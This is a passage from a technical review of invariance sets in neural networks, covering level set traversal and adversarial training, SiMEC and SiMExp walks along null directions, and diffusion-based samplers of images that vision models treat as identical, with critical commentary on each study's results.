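and every blend of this image with the source has exactly that score too. The image's distance from the target is |w · (x_t − x_s)|/‖w‖. For a given difference in score, the distance is shorter if the function is steeper. By the same reasoning, the tiny distance for the normal ResNet-50 partly reflects how sensitive the network is near the target. Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to small changes, which fits the greater distances in the table. The paper treats its outputs as evidence that networks are too insensitive, but how close they get to the target also depends on the opposite fault.

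### Triangles and adversarial training

To see whether confidence is also high between the limbs, Balasubramanian and colleagues formed triangles with the source at one corner and two of its outputs at the others. Each source has five outputs and therefore ten triangles. They measured the confidence at 66 evenly spaced points in each triangle, each a weighted average of the three corner images.

In the normal ResNet-50, an average of 51 per cent of the points in each triangle had a confidence within 0.1 of the source's, and allowing a drop of 0.3 raised the share only to 54 per cent. Most points therefore had either nearly the source's confidence or much less. For the adversarially trained ResNet-50, the shares were 79 and 88 per cent. Its sources had lower confidence, which lowered the thresholds, but this doesn't explain the difference. 79 per cent of its points were above a threshold of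 about 0.78, while only 54 per cent of the normal network's points were above a threshold of about 0.69.

The averages of 0.56 and 0.83 overstate the confidence in the rest of each triangle because they include the two sides that start at the source, where confidence was already known to be high. These sides contain 21 of the 66 points in the triangular grid, which has 11 points along each side. If those 21 points have the average confidence of the straight paths, the other 45 average about 0.37 in the normal network and 0.78 in the adversarially trained one.

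Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that adversarial training worsens under-sensitivity, even well beyond the small changes used in training. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the adversarially trained network's walks stopped further from their targets, and triangles have higher confidence when their corners are further from the targets. In the normal ResNet-50, average confidence over the triangles fell from 0.91 after 100 rounds to 0.70 after 200, 0.61 after 300 and 0.56 after 400. At an RMSE of about 0.03, where the adversarially trained network's walks ended, the normal network would average roughly 0.64. That is still clearly below the adversarially trained network's 0.83, though the gap is smaller. Even at the same RMSE, the corners aren't fully comparable, since some pixels in the adversarially trained network's outputs remained very far from the target.

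DeiT-S, unlike the other architecture, gives little support to the general claim about adversarial training. Adversarial training lowered its average confidence over the triangles from 0.68 to 0.59, and the share of points within 0.1 of the source's confidence from 67 to 43 per cent. The share was slightly higher for the adversarially trained version only when the allowed drop was 0.3, at 76 per cent against 73. That version was also less confident on the source photographs, which accounts for much of the difference in the averages.

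The CIFAR-10 results are closer to those for ResNet-50, but the problem of unequal distances is worse. In three adversarially trained networks, over 99 per cent of the points were within 0.1 of the source's confidence, compared with 81 per cent in a normal network. But the adversarially trained networks' outputs were 0.11 to 0.13 from the targets, while the normal network's were 0.02 away.

Newer measurements suggest one reason why adversarial training might fill the triangles. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured the decision boundaries of ResNets around 100 CIFAR-10 photographs. They searched for the smallest change that altered the label, then for the smallest one at right angles to it, and so on for 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly, both along these directions and between them. Adversarial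 training moved the boundary further away and made it flatter. A flatter boundary has fewer dents, so if a triangle's corners are on one side, more of the triangle should be on that side too. The measurements also count against the idea that regions with a different label reach a photograph only in isolated spikes, so the limbs may not be extremely thin at their tips. However, Paiton and colleagues measured the boundary close to real photographs, and most of a triangle consists of blends far from any photograph.

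### Two arguments for the extra room

Balasubramanian and colleagues give an argument for why ReLU networks can have long straight paths of constant output. The gradient of a score is constant inside each linear region, so a straight line through n regions has at most n different gradients along it. The vectors perpendicular to all of these gradients form a space of at least d − n dimensions, where d is the number of input values. Moving along any of these vectors leaves the score unchanged within each of the n regions. For a photograph with 150,528 values and a line through 1,000 regions, at least 149,528 dimensions remain.

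This count of directions does not show that any of them leads towards a given dog. The direction from a goose to a dog is not random with respect to a network that has learned to tell them apart. If it were, its projection onto the remaining space would keep, on average, 99.3 per cent of its squared length, and a move along the projection would miss the dog by only about 8 per cent of the original distance. The projected line may also pass through other regions, where the gradients differ.

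The second argument concerns models whose output has as many numbers as their input. The researchers explicitly set it apart from classification. Suppose that f(x) = Ax, where A is a square matrix of full rank. No two inputs then share an output, so the question is how little the output can change when the input changes by a vector of length 1. The answer is the smallest singular value of A, σ_min, and the greatest possible change is the largest singular value, σ_max. Their ratio,

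κ = σ_max/σ_min,

is the condition number. If κ is 1,000, for example, and the largest change is 1, then some direction changes the output by only 0.001. Multiplying A by 1,000 raises the smallest change to 1 but the largest to 1,000. Rescaling can therefore exchange one kind of error for the other without removing both.

The dilemma arises only when κ is large. A rotation matrix has κ = 1, so input changes of equal size change the output by the same amount, whatever their direction. The argument does not show that adversarial training must lead to a large κ.

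### Related tests on newer networks

Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, ran a related test on newer networks by blending sets of four real images with the same predicted label. Every blend they checked kept that label in 15.9 per cent of the sets for ResNet-50, 27.9 per cent for the vision transformer ViT-B/16 and 41.5 per cent for Swin-T, a more recent transformer. Blends of real images that share a label therefore often leave that label's region too. The test tracked labels, not confidence, so these percentages are not directly comparable with those for the triangles.

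Salman, Shams and Liu (2024), in *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers*, studied CLIP and ImageBind, models that turn an image into an embedding, a list of numbers that other programs can use for many tasks. They adjusted one photograph by gradient descent until its embedding nearly matched that of a very different photograph. The changes were so slight that the researchers multiplied them by 50 to make them visible in print. ImageBind then put the altered photograph in the same class as the second photograph. Matching an embedding is much stricter than keeping one class's confidence high, because every number in the list has to match. But the researchers matched only the end points and did not trace a path of constant embedding between them.

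## Following the input directions that leave every output unchanged

Level Set Traversal keeps one class's confidence high but lets the network's other outputs change. A walk inside an invariance set must hold every output constant, so it can only follow null directions, along which no output changes to first order. *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks II* (Benfenati and Marta, 2021) gives an algorithm for such walks in small networks, and later papers extended it to image classifiers and language models.

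### The pullback metric

If an input moves by a small step v, the output moves by roughly Jv, where J is the Jacobian. Let g be a matrix that defines lengths in the output space. The squared length of the output's movement is then

(Jv)ᵀ g (Jv) = vᵀ(JᵀgJ)v.

The pullback metric G = JᵀgJ measures an input step v by how far it moves the output. When distances between outputs are Euclidean, g is the identity matrix, so G = JᵀJ and the length of v is ‖Jv‖. *Task-Induced Riemannian Metrics for Vision Transformer Feature Spaces* (2026) uses the same construction to study what vision transformers compute internally.

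A small step of length h along an eigenvector v of G with eigenvalue λ moves the output by about h√λ. If λ = 0, then Jv = 0, so v is a null direction. Every tangent to the invariance set is a null direction, and where J has constant rank, every null direction is also tangent to the set.

In their 2022 theory paper, Benfenati and Marta prove that the length of an input curve under G equals the ordinary length of the path its outputs trace. A curve that follows a null direction at every point has length zero, so the output does not change along it.

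For example, take f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = (x₁² + x₂², x₃) at the point (1, 0, 5). The rows of J are (2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so

JᵀJ = diag(4, 0, 1).

The only null direction is the second axis. The invariance set is the circle x₁² + x₂² = 1 at height x₃ = 5, and its tangent at this point lies along the second axis.

### SiMEC and SiMExp

The Singular Metric Equivalence Class algorithm, or SiMEC, walks along the set:

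1. Compute J at the current input, and from it G.
2. Find the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of G.
3. Choose an eigenvector whose eigenvalue is zero, or a random combination of several.
4. Take a step of length h along it.
5. Start again from the new input.

When there is only one null direction, software may return either v or −v, and a change of sign would make the walk retrace its path. SiMEC therefore flips the sign of any eigenvector that points against the previous step.

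The companion algorithm, SiMExp, chooses an eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue to reach a different output. In the example, a step of 0.1 along the first axis, where λ = 4, should change the output by about 0.2, and it raises the first output from 1 to 1.21. A long step can still end at the original output. For example, a step of −2 along the same axis leads to (−1, 0, 5), on the opposite side of the circle.

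SiMEC's own steps also change the output slightly. A step of 0.1 along the second axis leads to (1, 0.1, 5), where the first output is 1.01 instead of 1. A step of length h adds h². Every later step is again at right angles to the radius and adds the same amount, so after K steps the first output is

1 + Kh².

One trip around the circle takes roughly 2π/h steps, so the total error is about 2πh. Making the steps ten times shorter reduces the error per step a hundredfold, but the error over a given distance only tenfold. Level Set Traversal corrects this drift in every round, whereas SiMEC relies on small steps.

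Benfenati and Marta suggest monitoring the walk's "energy", the sum of the squared lengths of its steps under G. This can miss the drift. At (1, 0, 5), the step along the second axis has length zero under G, although it changed the output by 0.01. Running each new point through the network and comparing the outputs is safer.

### Assumptions and separate pieces

The theory assumes that every layer is smooth and that every weight matrix (the coefficients of a layer) has full rank. Benfenati and Marta point out that a matrix with random entries has full rank with probability 1. From these assumptions they conclude that the rank of G is the same everywhere, but this can fail when a network first widens and then narrows. For example,

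f(x) = log(1 + e^x) + log(1 + e^(−x))

is a network with one input, two smooth hidden units and one output. Both of its weight matrices have full rank, yet its derivative is zero at x = 0 and nonzero everywhere else. In a later paper, Benfenati and Marta (2024), in *A singular Riemannian Geometry Approach to Deep Neural Networks III*, avoid the problem for single-output functions by excluding points with a zero gradient.

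The "equivalence class" in these papers contains only the inputs that a null curve can reach from the starting point. These inputs all have the same output, but they form only one connected piece of the invariance set, which may have others. For example, the function e^(x₁) cos x₂ has a gradient that is never zero, and its level set at 0 consists of infinitely many parallel lines, x₂ = π/2 + kπ for every integer k. SiMEC would follow the line it starts on and never find the others.

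ReLU networks need separate treatment because the rank of G can change where a unit switches. The 2024 paper argues that each class lies within a single linear region, and proposes stopping the walk when G jumps. The argument fails when a later layer adds up several units. For example, the two-unit network ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − 1 has a connected level set at 0 that crosses three regions. A walk along the middle segment would stop at (1, 0), where G changes from a matrix of ones to diag(1, 0), but the set continues along a ray that a walk without the stopping rule would follow. Benfenati and Marta also consider the walk without this rule more convenient in high dimensions, because checking G for jumps is slow and numerical errors blur the boundaries anyway.

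### Learned functions on the plane

The 2021 experiments used networks with two inputs and one output, so Benfenati and Marta could draw the level curves and compare them with the correct ones. One network, with two hidden layers of five units, learned the function e^(x² + y² − 2), whose level curves are circles. The researchers started SiMEC at (0.25, 0.25) and took 1.5 million steps of length 2 × 10⁻⁶. The walk closed into a near-circle, and the network's output was 0.154072 throughout.

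They then tried 150 steps of length 0.05, and the curve soon left the circle, as the drift formula predicts. For the exact function, the squared distance from the origin would grow from 0.125 to 0.125 + 150 × 0.05² = 0.5, so the radius would double. With the smaller steps, the squared distance would grow by only 0.000006 in total.

When the researchers trained the same network less thoroughly, SiMEC produced an egg-shaped curve. The output was again constant along it, at 0.141256, and smaller steps gave the same curve. The error was therefore in the network, which had learned the wrong function, and the curve's shape showed where that function was wrong. Another network learned to predict the temperature of a gas from its pressure and volume. Its level curve matched the true curve of constant temperature only when the network was well trained.

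The last network learned to classify points by whether they lie above the curve y = sin x. To map the region where its confidence in "above" exceeded 90 per cent, Benfenati and Marta used SiMExp to move from one level to the next and SiMEC to follow each level curve. They started at (0, 0.5) and kept both inputs within the range of the training data, which ended at y = 1. The map had a gap near the top, roughly between x = 0.2 and x = 2.2, because the level curves through that area met SiMExp's path only above y = 1. The gap filled when they let the search continue to y = 1.5.

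Pixel values in an image must also stay within a fixed range. A walk that reaches the edge of that range can stop or project the point back into it. Projection introduces another error, since it doesn't generally move the point along a null direction.

### Random walks from a digit

An MNIST image has hundreds of null directions, too many to cover with a grid. Benfenati and Marta therefore follow a single path and choose a random combination of null directions at each step.

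SiMEC and SiMExp were tested on a small convolutional network with 98 per cent accuracy. After 1,000 SiMEC steps from an image of a 0, the network still gave the label "0" a probability of 99.78114 per cent, unchanged to every digit reported. A 5 likewise kept its probability of 99.63834 per cent. With SiMExp, 1,000 steps turned a 4 into an image that the network labelled a 9 with a probability of about 70 per cent.

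The paper estimates that the walk has a 0.06 per cent chance of returning to an image it has already visited, but the walk could still stay close to its start. If the directions of successive steps are unrelated, a walk of K steps of length h typically ends about h√K from its start, so 1,000 steps take it about as far as 32 steps in a straight line. The experiment confirms that SiMEC preserves the output near the original digit but, unlike the metamers of invertible networks, it doesn't show whether the same set contains a different digit further away.

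### Image and text transformers

Text consists of separate tokens (words or parts of words), so one sentence can't change gradually into another. But a transformer first converts each token or image patch into an embedding, which can vary continuously. *Unveiling Transformer Perception by Exploring Input Manifolds* (Benfenati, Ferrara and colleagues, 2025) applies SiMEC and SiMExp to these embeddings.

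To show people the results, they had to turn the embeddings back into images or text. They built their vision transformers with an invertible embedding layer, which they ran backwards to recover the pixels. For text they used BERT, a 2018 language model that learned to fill in masked words. Its word-predicting layers map an altered embedding to a token, which replaces the original. For a BERT that classifies sentences, they took these layers from a word-predicting version of the same architecture. They also kept the embeddings within a box calculated from the range of possible inputs, though this box contains many embeddings that no real input produces.

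They trained vision transformers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and used existing BERT models for two sets of sentences. One set, WinoBias, tests for gender bias through masked words, and the other contains comments to classify as neutral, offensive or hateful. Each run took 1,000 steps. The algorithms changed every patch of an image, but in text they changed only the token that most influenced the answer. The table gives the average probability of the originally predicted class or word and, for the larger of two step sizes, the average number of times per run that two classes swapped places in the network's ranking.

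| Data | Probability, SiMEC | Probability, SiMExp | Swaps, SiMEC | Swaps, SiMExp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.983 | 0.844 | 0.07 | 11.91 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.878 | 0.705 | 0.12 | 18.70 |
| WinoBias | 0.610 | 0.503 | 0 | 3.25 |
| Hate speech | 0.884 | 0.439 | 0 | 3.64 |

SiMEC held the probability constant in all four cases, while SiMExp lowered it and sometimes changed the prediction. In one run on CIFAR-10, SiMExp altered a photograph of a cat until the network labelled it a dog, though it still looked like a cat. With steps a tenth as long, SiMEC caused no swaps on CIFAR-10 and 0.03 per run on MNIST, as expected if drift caused the swaps.

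Benfenati and colleagues compared SiMEC with a method that adds the gradient of the class probability and random noise at each step. Adding the gradient raises the probability, so this method isn't designed to hold it constant. Random steps of the same length would have been a more informative comparison. With ten classes, only nine probabilities can vary independently, so in a 1,000-dimensional space a random direction has on average less than 1 per cent of its squared length outside the null directions. Plain noise might therefore preserve the output fairly well.

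Decoding can also change the output, because a decoded token's embedding generally differs from the one the walk reached. The researchers measured the difference in predicted probabilities using the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. The median was 0.0 for SiMEC and 0.049 for SiMExp. But small movements can also disappear in decoding. In the paper's example from the hate-speech data, the sentence decoded after 760 SiMEC steps is identical to the original, so its prediction had to be the same. Averaged over the experiments, the decoded pixels or tokens changed by 0.002 from one iteration to the next with SiMEC, compared with 0.083 with SiMExp. Whether two different prompts can produce the same output is a separate question about discrete text.

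The preprint of this paper, by Benfenati, Ferrara and colleagues (2024), compared SiMEC with a faster search for MNIST images that keep their label. In the 339 seconds that SiMEC needed for 1,000 images, the other search produced up to 36,000. On average, only 19 of these had enough contrast to be useful, while all of SiMEC's images did. The faster search took up to 36 times as many steps. It picked a new random direction about a fifth of the time, and otherwise kept its previous direction, plus some noise, as long as the label stayed the same. It may therefore have ended up much further from the original digit than SiMEC did, which may partly explain SiMEC's advantage in this test.

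The preprint also used large eigenvalues to find the tokens that influence a prediction most. On comments in which people had marked the offensive words, this ranking had an average similarity of 0.707 to the human marks, compared with 0.700 for an established method called Relevancy. The authors call their method more effective, but the difference is much smaller than the standard deviation of about 0.3 between comments.

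### Nearly null directions and cost

Because of rounding, an eigenvalue that should be zero rarely comes out as exactly zero, and it can even be slightly negative. SiMEC therefore needs a threshold below which an eigenvalue counts as zero. If the threshold is too high, the walk follows directions that slowly change the output.

The threshold is hard to choose when a classifier is confident. Suppose a two-class network is 99.78 per cent confident, and moving one unit in some direction lowers the leading logit's margin by 1. Because softmax is nearly flat at this confidence, the eigenvalue for the two probabilities is only about 10⁻⁵. An algorithm could easily wrongly treat the direction as null, even though following it for just over six units would erase the margin and change the label.

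A different output metric g reduces this problem. *FishBack* (2026), a paper on controlling transformers by altering their internal activations, uses the Fisher information of the softmax output, which gives more weight to changes in small probabilities. In the two-class example, it raises the eigenvalue to about 0.002. The paper also shows how the metric passes back through a layer with Jacobian A:

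G_before = Aᵀ G_after A.

Distortions multiply from layer to layer. If each of twelve layers shrinks a vector to 0.3 of its length, the final length is about 5 × 10⁻⁷ of the original and the corresponding eigenvalue is about 3 × 10⁻¹³. If the largest eigenvalue is 1, 32-bit floating-point arithmetic can't reliably distinguish the smaller one from zero.

Some networks may have no exact null directions. To predict a masked word, BERT computes a probability for each of tens of thousands of tokens, while the embedding of one input token typically has 768 numbers. With more outputs than inputs, the Jacobian can have full column rank, which leaves no null direction. In the WinoBias experiment, SiMEC may therefore have followed directions that were only nearly null.

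The step size raises a related problem. The preprint set it to 1/√λ_max, and the published version to

h = η√(λ_min/λ_max),

where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue that counts as nonzero and η is 1 or 10. In the circle example, both rules give h = 0.5 when η = 1, and a single step then raises the first output from 1 to 1.25. Neither rule accounts for how sharply the set curves, which is what causes the drift. The published rule also depends on the threshold, because a tiny eigenvalue just above it makes the steps tiny as well.

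Finding all the eigenvectors takes time proportional to n³ for an embedding with n numbers, so doubling n makes it take eight times as long. On a modern graphics processor, Benfenati and colleagues needed 0.05 seconds per patch for each step on MNIST and 0.31 seconds per token for each step on hate speech. At the hate speech rate, 1,000 steps on one token would take about five minutes. They plan to use partial decompositions for larger models.

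When a network has few outputs, a random null step doesn't require the eigenvectors at all. If the rows of J are independent, one can take any random vector v and compute

v − Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹Jv.

The result is perpendicular to every row of J. For the ten logits of an MNIST classifier, computing it requires solving ten equations in ten unknowns instead of decomposing a 784 by 784 matrix. With a single output, the formula reduces to the subtraction that Level Set Traversal performs in each round.

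## Sampling realistic images that a vision model cannot tell apart

A random walk along null directions is not constrained to stay near realistic images, which make up only a tiny part of an invariance set. Learning which realistic differences a model ignores requires a sampling method that favours the kinds of images the model is likely to receive.

*Bayes-TrEx* (Booth, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a classifier that separates corgis from loaves of bread. One can alter any image until the classifier gives each class a probability of one half, but the result is so unlikely to occur in practice that we learn little from it about the classifier's typical behaviour. A realistic image that gets the same probabilities is more informative.

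### The distribution on the set

Let φ be the part of the model that maps an input to the chosen output, and let h = φ(x₀) for an image x₀. The goal is to sample from p(x | h), the distribution of realistic images whose output is h, where p(x) is the data distribution. Images outside the invariance set have probability zero under p(x | h).

Within the set, the density depends on the slope of φ as well as on p(x). Imagine drawing many images from p(x) and keeping those whose output is within a small tolerance of h. The tolerance makes the set thicker where φ changes slowly, so more images pass there. For a single output g, the density along the level set is therefore proportional to

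p(x) / ‖∇g(x)‖.

On the ellipse x₁² + 4x₂² = 4, the gradient has length 4 at (2, 0) and 8 at (0, 1). If p(x) is equal at both points, samples will be twice as dense around (2, 0) as around (0, 1).

Rousselot and colleagues judge a sampler by two measures. Fidelity is how closely a sample x̃ matches the target output, and they measure it by the fibre loss,

L = ‖φ(x̃) − h‖².

Consistency is how well the samples reproduce p(x | h) along the set. A program that always returned the original image would have zero fibre loss but very poor consistency. Fidelity is easy to measure for any model, but measuring consistency requires knowing p(x | h), which nobody knows for photographs.

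### Samplers from 2020 to 2025

Booth and colleagues fixed a classifier's confidence and sampled images that produce it. A random search would almost never land exactly on a level set, so they included images whose confidence was close to the target. They weighted each image by its probability p(x) and by a bell curve of width 0.05 around the target confidence. They then sampled with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that visits each region in proportion to its total weight. For MNIST, they ran it in the probabilistic programming language Pyro and used a generative network to supply p(x).

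One computer-generated scene found by the sampler contained only cubes and cylinders, but the classifier was 97.1 per cent confident that it contained one sphere. Removing a small red cylinder reduced that confidence to 0.1 per cent. The sampler found no digit to which the MNIST classifier assigned equal probabilities of being 0 and 7. Realistic images of such digits may not exist, or the sampler may have missed them. The method usually fixed only one or two quantities, so its samples share much less than a full vector of logits.

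Rombach, Esser and Ommer (2020), in *Making Sense of CNNs*, sampled images with the same hidden activations. They trained an autoencoder, which compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs the image from it. They then trained an invertible network that, given the activations h, turns the code into a list v of normally distributed random numbers. To sample an image, they kept h fixed, drew a new v, ran the invertible network backwards and decoded the resulting code. Metameric sampling also keeps one part of a code and replaces the other, but it requires the classifier itself to be invertible.

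They applied this to FaceNet, a face-recognition network. Pose varied more between samples at deeper layers, as one would want. But glasses stayed visible at every layer, so FaceNet apparently treats them as part of a person's identity and may fail to recognise someone who puts them on.

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020), in *Learning Invariances for Interpretability using Supervised VAE*, trained the classifier and the generator together. Their variational autoencoder, an autoencoder that learns a probability distribution over codes, uses some of the numbers in each code for the class and the rest for everything else. Resampling the rest should not change the label, and they checked this by classifying the decoded images again. The approach can be used only to explain classifiers built this way, and theirs was at most about 74 per cent accurate on CIFAR-10.

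The generator that Teterwak and colleagues trained to reconstruct photographs from logits also takes random noise as an input. Changing the noise mostly changed an object's pose, size and position. But when they passed reconstructions of correctly classified photographs back through the classifier, only 54 per cent kept their label for the adversarially trained ResNet and 49 per cent for the standard one. About half of the reconstructions were therefore outside the original decision region and could not have had the original logits.

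Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021), in *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, used diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images and can then produce new images from pure noise in many small steps. They trained a separate model for each representation, with h as an extra input. Self-supervised training had rewarded the networks they studied for giving altered copies of an image the same output. Yet samples that shared the main network's activations still had the original's scale and colours. Only samples that shared the activations of the small output network, which users normally discard after training, varied freely in many such properties.

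Samples for a network trained on labels varied more than those for the self-supervised networks, but they matched the original image's activations less closely. For each sample, Bordes and colleagues ranked 50,000 validation images by how close their activations were to the sample's. The original image almost always ranked first with most of the self-supervised networks, but its average rank was 5.65 with the label-trained network. Some of the extra variety may therefore come from samples that fall outside the invariance set.

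Shirahama, Yamashita and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Space Analysis by Guided Diffusion Model*, measured how large the misses could be. For a label-trained ResNet-50, images from the generator of Bordes and colleagues had an average fibre loss of 277, compared with 70.7 for the nearest real image in a large dataset. Shirahama and colleagues reduced the average to 8.6 by taking an existing diffusion model and correcting each denoising step to lower the fibre loss. This required no training, but one image took about two and a half hours on a consumer graphics card.

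### Guiding a pretrained diffusion model

Rousselot and colleagues published a faster method of this kind in March 2026. They contrast it with earlier work that trains a generator for every model, although Shirahama and colleagues had dispensed with that training six months before. Their method adapts an existing guidance technique called non-linear diffusion trajectory matching. It starts from an image x_T of pure noise and repeats four steps:

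1. From the current noisy image x_t, let the diffusion model estimate the finished image.
2. Add the same level of noise to the original photograph, let the diffusion model estimate the finished image from that too, and compute φ of this estimate. This is the target for the current step.
3. Find a correction u that brings φ of the first estimate close to the target. The quantity to minimise is the squared mismatch plus a small penalty on the size of u, and four to eight steps of gradient descent from u = 0 usually suffice.
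4. Add the correction, scaled by a guidance strength γ, to x_t and remove a little noise.

Suppose that an image has two pixels and φ(x) = x₁ + x₂, with a target of 2. The current estimate is (0.5, 1.1), so φ is 1.6 and the squared mismatch is 0.16. The gradient is the same for both pixels, so the correction raises each by 0.2 and gives (0.7, 1.3), which matches the target. The difference between the pixels is still 0.6, because guidance changes only their sum and the diffusion model alone determines the difference. In a real model, the gradient also passes through the diffusion network, so guidance can affect properties that φ does not measure, but those properties still largely reflect what is typical under the diffusion model.

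The second step is Rousselot and colleagues' own modification. Early in the process, the estimate of the finished image is blurry, and forcing it to match the features of a sharp photograph produced unnatural colours and textures. Comparing one blurry estimate with another avoids this. Because this comparison could leak information about the original into the sample, they tested it with a model that discards colour, on 5,000 coloured digits that all had the same background colour. The samples showed no bias towards that colour.

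Training a conditional diffusion model on ImageNet takes an estimated time of about 14,000 minutes, after which each sample takes 0.3 minutes. A guided sample takes 1.8 minutes but doesn't need this training, so guidance takes less total time for up to about 9,300 samples.

### A benchmark with known invariances

The coloured digits come from a benchmark in which p(x | h) is known. Rousselot and colleagues coloured MNIST digits by choosing a random background value c for each of the three colour channels and setting the digit to c + 0.5, minus 1 if that exceeds 1. For example, a background of 0.7 gives a digit value of 0.2. The model reverses this formula to recover the grey digit, then passes it through an autoencoder that preserves almost everything. It therefore ignores the choice of colours and almost nothing else, so each invariance set is essentially a three-dimensional family containing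 one digit in every permitted colour.

Mistakes in colour show up in the fibre loss. If a sample has a background of 0.7 but a digit of 0.3, the model recovers an ink value of

(0.3 − 0.7) / (0.2 − 0.7) = 0.8

instead of 1, so the digit looks faded to the autoencoder. Consistency depends on how often each colour occurs. In each channel, 60 per cent of backgrounds cluster around 0.7, 35 per cent around 0.5 and 5 per cent around 0.1. A sampler that always chose 0.7 could have perfect fidelity while missing 40 per cent of the distribution in every channel.

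Rousselot and colleagues compared guidance with several kinds of conditional generator, some of which they trained with the fibre loss as an additional penalty. Samplers that came closest to the set generally reproduced the colour distribution less well. Conditional diffusion models and the closely related flow-matching models had excellent consistency, but adding the fibre loss to their training took the most computation. For large image models, only fidelity to the set can be compared.

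### How close is close enough?

A fibre loss is hard to interpret without reference values for the same model. Rousselot and colleagues take one reference value from the nearest real image. For some models, they take another from a copy of the original altered with the augmentations used to train DINOv2, a self-supervised image encoder.

| Model | Images | Samples | Nearest real image | Altered copy |
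|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | ImageNet | 273 | 1,225 | 440 |
| InceptionV3 | ImageNet | 34.8 | 123.9 | 94.9 |
| DINOv2 | conflicting shape and texture | 487 | 1,069 | 946 |
| ResNet-50 | conflicting shape and texture | 38.1 | 74.9 | 101.3 |
| BiomedCLIP classifier | chest X-rays | 4.9 | 23.3 | not given |
| ConvNeXt classifier | chest X-rays | 1.2 | 10.9 | not given |
| Qwen-2B image encoder | chest X-rays | 5.5 | 17.8 | not given |

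The samples are closer to the target than the nearest real image in every row, but the losses are squared distances, which makes the advantage look larger than it is. For DINOv2 on ImageNet, the typical distance is √273 ≈ 16.5 for the samples and √1,225 = 35 for the nearest photograph, so the samples are still almost half as far away as the photograph. For ResNet-50 they are about 70 per cent as far. The samples are near the invariance set, and whether the remaining gap matters depends on how it affects the rest of the model's computation. One can at least check whether the model gives the sample and the target the same label, as Teterwak and colleagues did.

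A sample can match the target because the model ignores the visible difference between them or because invisible details compensate for it, and a lower loss doesn't show which of these happened. Rousselot and colleagues tried to refine a coloured digit with about 100 steps of gradient descent on its pixels. Tiny changes to single pixels lowered the loss by exploiting small flaws in the autoencoder, much as an adversarial attack would, but the visible colour error remained. When they adjusted an autoencoder's latent code instead of the pixels, the refinement corrected the colours and kept the digit's shape.

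Three students rated the images that Shirahama and colleagues generated for ResNet-50, and 17 per cent of the ratings were "unrecognisable". For CLIP's image encoder, one sample had activations very close to those of a grey fox, but nobody could make out a fox in it. Shirahama and colleagues suggest that CLIP has an immature concept of grey foxes, but they also acknowledge that their generator could be improved. A distorted image alone doesn't show whether the vision model or the generator caused the distortion.

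### DINOv2 and InceptionV3

In the DINOv2 samples, the main object kept its position and orientation, as Bordes and colleagues had found for other self-supervised networks. To check whether the samples still showed the same things, Rousselot and colleagues ran them through ConvNeXt-L, a separate ImageNet classifier. Its top five predictions included the original class for 81 per cent of the samples, compared with 96 per cent for real photographs.

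They studied InceptionV3 because researchers use it to score image generators. The Fréchet Inception distance (FID) compares the mean and covariance of InceptionV3's activations on generated images with those on real ones, and a lower score is better. If a generator's errors lie along InceptionV3's invariance sets, they don't affect the score.

Rousselot and colleagues produced such errors deliberately. They sampled from the invariance sets of the PyTorch version of InceptionV3, then computed the samples' FID with that version and with the TensorFlow version, for which FID was originally defined. The FID was 3.81 with the PyTorch version, which would be excellent, but 33.52 with the TensorFlow version. The unguided diffusion model scored 26.21 with the TensorFlow version. The DINOv2 samples had similar scores with both versions, 28.34 with TensorFlow and 29.68 with PyTorch, so the gap is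 specific to samples that target one of them.

ConvNeXt-L's top-five accuracy on these InceptionV3 samples was only 51 per cent. Rousselot and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the samples show "no concerning qualities" and that using InceptionV3 for FID is justified. Picking five of the 1,000 classes at random would succeed 0.5 per cent of the time, so the samples certainly keep much of the original content. But for almost half of them, the original class is no longer among a good classifier's top five classes, even though the score computed from the sampled network is close to perfect.

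None of the possible explanations supports the conclusion that the sets are harmless. If the samples share InceptionV3's activations with the originals, then InceptionV3 must give them the same labels, and ConvNeXt-L's labels differ because of changes in content that do not affect InceptionV3's. If the samples are too far from the sets, or if guidance has damaged them in ways that cause ConvNeXt-L to mislabel them, then they are poor evidence about whether the sets are harmless. Poor image quality in general is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the same diffusion model produced the DINOv2 samples. Labeling the samples with InceptionV3 and with human raters would help to distinguish these cases.

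### Shape against texture

Another experiment used images in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Networks trained on ImageNet often classify such images by texture. Rombach and colleagues had reported this bias in samples from the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50. When they removed an object's texture, the samples no longer showed the object, but a patch of pure texture was enough to produce valid images of the object's class.

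Rousselot and colleagues sampled from the same depth of a ResNet-50 but found that the layer still encodes shape, and that the preference for texture arises in the final linear layer. The two findings are compatible if the layer encodes both shape and texture, one more strongly than the other. However, the studies also used different samplers, and neither isolated the effect of the sampler.

ConvNeXt-L gave the correct shape label for 25 per cent of the original images and 35 per cent of the DINOv2 samples. Rousselot and colleagues interpret the increase as evidence that DINOv2 mainly encodes shape. However, their diffusion model was trained on ordinary photographs, so it will tend to generate a cat with fur wherever DINOv2's activations don't determine the texture. A cat with fur is easier to classify by shape than one with elephant skin, so part of the increase could come from the diffusion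 model. Comparing DINOv2 samples with ResNet-50 samples is more reliable than comparing samples with originals, because the same diffusion model generated both sets of samples.

### Chest X-rays on which two classifiers disagree

Invariance sets can also show how two classifiers differ when they mostly agree on real images. Rousselot and colleagues trained two classifiers to detect five findings in CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. One adds a few layers to BiomedCLIP, an existing encoder for medical images, and the other is a ConvNeXt trained end to end on the X-rays. The BiomedCLIP classifier had an average AUROC (the probability of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one) of 0.69, and the ConvNeXt had 0.85.

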